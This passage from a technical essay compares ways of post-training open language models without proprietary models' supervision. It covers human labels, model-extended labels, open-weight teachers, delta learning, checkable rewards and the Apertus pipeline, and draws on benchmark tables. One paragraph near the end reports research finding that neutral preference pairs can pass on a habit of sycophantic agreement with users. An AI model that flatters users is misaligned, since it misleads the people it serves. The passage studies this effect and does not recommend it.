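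This removes proprietary labels and responses from the preference data but leaves the users' messages, which come from ShareGPT and WildChat and so were mostly written to ChatGPT.

Human labels don't appear to reduce a reward model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on several datasets and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both measure how often a model prefers a correct response to a flawed one.

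| Training data | Labels from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | people | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | people | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward's data | mostly ArmoRM | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also favours the English-only model, because Wang and colleagues singled it out after seeing the scores. Still, all three human-labelled sets did better than the one whose labels came mostly from ArmoRM, and so indirectly from GPT-4.

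RL with the English reward model then raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 79.3 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result still depends on Arena-Hard's judge, which is normally a GPT-4 model, and on Meta's earlier post-training of Llama 3.3, which used data Meta hasn't published. The result shows that human labels can improve a finished chat model, but not that they can produce one from a base model.

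Human labels can also carry biases. The English reward model preferred a short correct response to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias towards length depends on the data. Annotators may be swayed by length without noticing it or giving it as a reason. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the reasons annotators had written, and only 5.9% of them mentioned style.

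The larger obstacle is access. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he instead says "very few" do and calls HelpSteer the best example. He puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. Suppliers favour well-known customers with large budgets, and their contracts often restrict publication. A university group may therefore be unable to buy such data or to publish what it buys.

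The annotators might also consult chatbots. Wang and colleagues let them search the web but banned language-model tools. That ban is hard to enforce on thousands of people in 77 countries. If some of them pasted both responses into ChatGPT and copied its choice, GPT's preferences would enter the dataset as human labels.

### Human labels extended by models

A cheaper approach is to collect a few human labels and have models produce the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the July 2025 successor to Skywork-Reward. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million for training.

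The team worked through the first million or so pairs in rounds. People labelled a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger one, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds, the reward model checked the remaining millions of pairs. Existing labels stayed where it agreed with them, and language models decided the rest.

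Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs.

The labelling models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o4-mini, alongside open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues also list Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 for a final stage. That list probably covers later work too, because some models on it, such as GPT-OSS-120B, came out after July 2025. The human annotators could also consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but had to make the final decision themselves.

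The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model and 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. An experiment on an early round suggests how much the tools helped the human annotators.

| What the annotators had | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
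| The same, plus model-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Unassisted labelling added 0.4 points, which could be noise, since the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Most of the gain came when labellers had the notes and tools. Labelling by language models alone added only 0.1 points in a separate test. The combination of people with notes and tools evidently matters, but the team didn't test people with only open-weight assistants, so the contribution of the proprietary ones is unknown.

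Liu and colleagues also report that unassisted annotators matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs, while models guided by human examples matched them on 93%. That comparison is biased towards the models, because the people who made the gold labels had used similar models.

Skywork-Reward-V2 therefore adds human judgement to the pipeline but still relies on judgement from proprietary models. Developers who download the open-weight reward model, which is described as the product of "human-AI synergy", have to read an appendix to learn which AI was used.

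### Open-weight teachers

Replacing a proprietary teacher with an open-weight one avoids the proprietary company's terms of use, though the new teacher's licence may bring its own restrictions. Adhikesaven and colleagues found three datasets that Ai2 had rebuilt because of such restrictions when preparing data for a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. CraneMath follows the recipe of SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematics texts, but uses Qwen3 instead of Llama. CraneCode makes the same kind of change for code, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. MegaMatt uses Qwen3 to recreate a method from MegaMath, another mathematics dataset.

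Ai2 also filtered out the samples in Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data that involved Llama models. Together these steps largely settle whether Meta's licence applies to Olmo 3 through those datasets. But it's still unclear what Olmo 3 indirectly learned from, because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data. If US officials are right that Alibaba distilled American models, replacing Llama with Qwen could even have increased Olmo 3's indirect dependence on proprietary models.

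The audit didn't measure whether the change of teacher affected Olmo 3's scores. The best evidence on whether replacing a frontier model lowers performance is for judges. Ai2 got almost the same average score for Tulu 3 with Llama 3.1 405B's ratings as with GPT-4o's.

Relying on one open-weight model family could also bias the reward signal. Qwen3-32B generated some of Olmo 3's preference data and served as a judge in its RL. If preference leakage works during training as it does in evaluation, the judge will tend to reward responses that resemble its own. A judge from another family would avoid this, but it might itself have been trained on a proprietary model's outputs.

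### Learning from two weak models

Preference training may not need a strong model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it could write itself.

The first test counted the bold section headings in each response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading, because it had learned to add headings but not when to stop. After DPO on the reversed pairs, it wrote 1.1.

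The main experiment simplified Tulu 3's preference stage. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model, Tulu 3 8B after SFT, and the 271,000 prompts. They replaced the strong models that had written the responses, and they removed GPT-4o as the judge:

1. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote one response to each prompt.
2. Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote another.
3. The larger model's response always counted as the better one.
4. DPO trained the Tulu model on these pairs.

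| Model or preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B itself | 57.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| With Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| With Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| With Tulu 3's own data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| With Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

Data from the best pair of small models performed about as well as Tulu 3's data, since its lead of 0.4 points is too small to count as a win. GPT-4o's ratings for the original data cost about $10,000, already about a fiftieth of Lambert's typical contract for human data. The new recipe needs no ratings, and generating its chosen responses took about 6% of the original compute.

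Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the same small-model pairs. Its labels matched the rule of preferring the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs. Training on them gave an average score of 62.9, so GPT-4o's judgement did not improve the average here. The recipe also worked on an OLMo 2 model, which scored 55.0 with the small-model pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data.

The paper includes a proof for a simple classifier. Treat each model as an arrow, and let α be the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the perfect model's, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Training towards a teacher c and away from a weaker teacher r moves the student, on average, along the difference between their arrows. With a suitable amount of training in a large enough model, the student improves if

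(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where α₀ is the student's own value and s measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. Suppose the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.09, although both teachers are much worse than it is.

With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in similar directions, so s is usually close to zero. This holds less well for real language models, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes. The theorem helps explain the result, but the benchmark scores are stronger evidence for it.

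Widening the quality gap between paired responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 sizes and found that scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made Tulu worse, perhaps because DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were better than Tulu's own.

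Only the preference stage was free of proprietary supervision. The starting model had been trained on GPT-4o's responses during SFT, GPT-4o had written some of the prompts, and Qwen's training data are unknown. A clean test would start from a model whose SFT used only human-written responses. Until someone runs that test, the result could mean that GPT-4o's ratings are unnecessary once a model has been trained on GPT-4o's responses, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in 2024.

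*Olmo 3* (2025) applies delta learning to the preference stage of Ai2's Think models, which reason before they answer. It evidently uses a stronger teacher than the original experiment did, since some of the preference data came from Qwen3-32B, which is as large as the biggest Olmo 3 model. Pairing a strong model with a very weak one still removes the need for a judge, but it makes the pipeline depend on a strong teacher again. For the Instruct models, Ai2 combined such pairs with others that GPT-4.1 judged, so that pipeline also kept a proprietary judge.

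A gap between two models also includes differences that nobody chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral preference pairs can pass on a habit of agreeing with users. It tests data including Olmo 3's preference set and pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B. If the larger model flatters users more than the smaller one, DPO may push the student further in that direction, as it did with the bold headings. Choosing responses by model size leaves no way to penalise flattery, which a judge could be instructed to do.

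### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and for code it can run tests, so neither needs a judge. A program can also check whether a response follows some kinds of instructions. In his lecture, Lambert describes asking a model the same question with and without a constraint, such as writing only in lower case. A program confirms which response obeys the constraint, and the two form a preference pair without anyone rating them.

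Few questions about values have answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace no program can verify. Code is only partly checkable. Their annotators also considered comments and style, and a reward model trained only on those code labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, which are purely about correctness. What people want from code apparently differs considerably from what a test can confirm. A program is even less able to check whether a model should refuse a request or how it should discuss abortion.

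Proprietary models can still influence the questions after the judge is removed. In Tulu 3, GPT-4o wrote thousands of the instructions with checkable constraints. Some of the constraints in Olmo 3's instructions of this type come from IFEval, which Ai2 also uses to test the model, so a high IFEval score may partly reflect practice on the same kinds of constraint.

The starting model matters at least as much as the reward. Most RL with checkable rewards begins with a model that has already learned from a teacher. Even Ai2's RL-Zero models, which skip SFT, depend on Qwen. And since Qwen2.5-Math improved greatly even with random rewards, a large gain may come mostly from what the base model already knew. Checkable rewards are therefore a good replacement for a judge on some tasks, but they don't replace the teachers that the starting model learned from.

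### Apertus and its reward model

Apertus, a model family from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is one of the most thoroughly documented attempts to build an open and legally careful model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained their own base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they did not start from an undisclosed checkpoint. They excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if the opt-out came after the page was collected.

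For post-training, they accepted only data whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. They also excluded data with share-alike or unclear licences, and checked each part of a mixture separately. To measure how much this filtering hurt performance, they fine-tuned an early 8B version on Tulu 3's SFT data with and without the licence filter.

They report that the average over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.443 to 0.417. However, their table lists the same two figures for a single benchmark, BBQ, and the 13 printed scores average 0.466 before and 0.435 after. Either way, the loss is 6 to 7%. Nearly all of it comes from two versions of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, where scores fell from 0.538 to 0.391 and from 0.513 to 0.253. The average of the other 11 benchmarks hardly changed (0.455 and 0.456). A multilingual version of MMLU fell only from 0.529 to 0.500, so the larger drops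 may be due more to difficulty with a certain answer format than to lost knowledge.

The licence filter for Apertus did not exclude text from proprietary models. About 10% of the 4.2 million examples in the final SFT data come from two such sources: 298,556 WildChat conversations with replies from GPT models, and 125,522 of the mathematics examples that GPT-4o produced for Tulu 3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also removed text that named organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so that Apertus would not misidentify its origin. As with Tulu 3, this makes the teacher models harder to recognise but does not reduce their influence.

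The preference stage also depended on proprietary models, though less visibly. Apertus and five Llama and Qwen models wrote responses. For 380,537 ordinary prompts, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe this reward model as trained on pairs from a "human-AI annotation pipeline". That pipeline included Claude and GPT-4o. Proprietary judgement therefore reached Apertus through a reward model that anyone can download, and a reader of the Apertus report alone would not learn which companies' models had supplied it.

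The training method uses only the ranking of these scores. A response's reward is the share of ten responses sampled from Apertus that score no higher than it does, so one that matches or beats nine of the ten gets 0.9. This protects against odd features of the reward model's scale, but it passes on any bias in how the reward model ranks responses.

For 72,698 controversial prompts, the team used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, to score each response from 1 to 9 against a Swiss AI Charter the team had written. The charter has 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, respecting autonomy and keeping people in control. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, average agreement with the articles was 97.3%.

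This is probably the most independent part of Apertus's alignment, since people wrote the standard and other people had a chance to reject it. But the survey asked about general principles, and nearly everyone supports preventing harm. Applying a principle to a particular case is harder, and the team used Qwen to do that. Qwen also classified which prompts were controversial, with 73% accuracy against human labels. The team could have checked Qwen's rankings by having Swiss residents rank a sample of the same responses.

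### How the pipelines compare

The table applies the three meanings of independence to whole pipelines, including the starting model. "Unknown" means the answer depends on training data or processing steps that nobody has fully disclosed.

| Pipeline | No proprietary text? | No proprietary judgement? | Shown to work without either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 with HelpSteer3 labels | Unknown before the preference stage | Unknown before the preference stage | Only for improving a finished chat model |
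| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No | No | No |
| Tulu 3 SFT with delta learning | No, because of the SFT data | None known in the preference stage; Qwen unknown | Only for the preference stage |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Probably not | No, because GPT-4.1 judged some of the preference pairs | No |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Unknown, partly because of Qwen | Unknown, partly because of Qwen | Unknown |
| Apertus | No, because of the SFT data | No, because of Skywork-Reward-V2 | Not tested |
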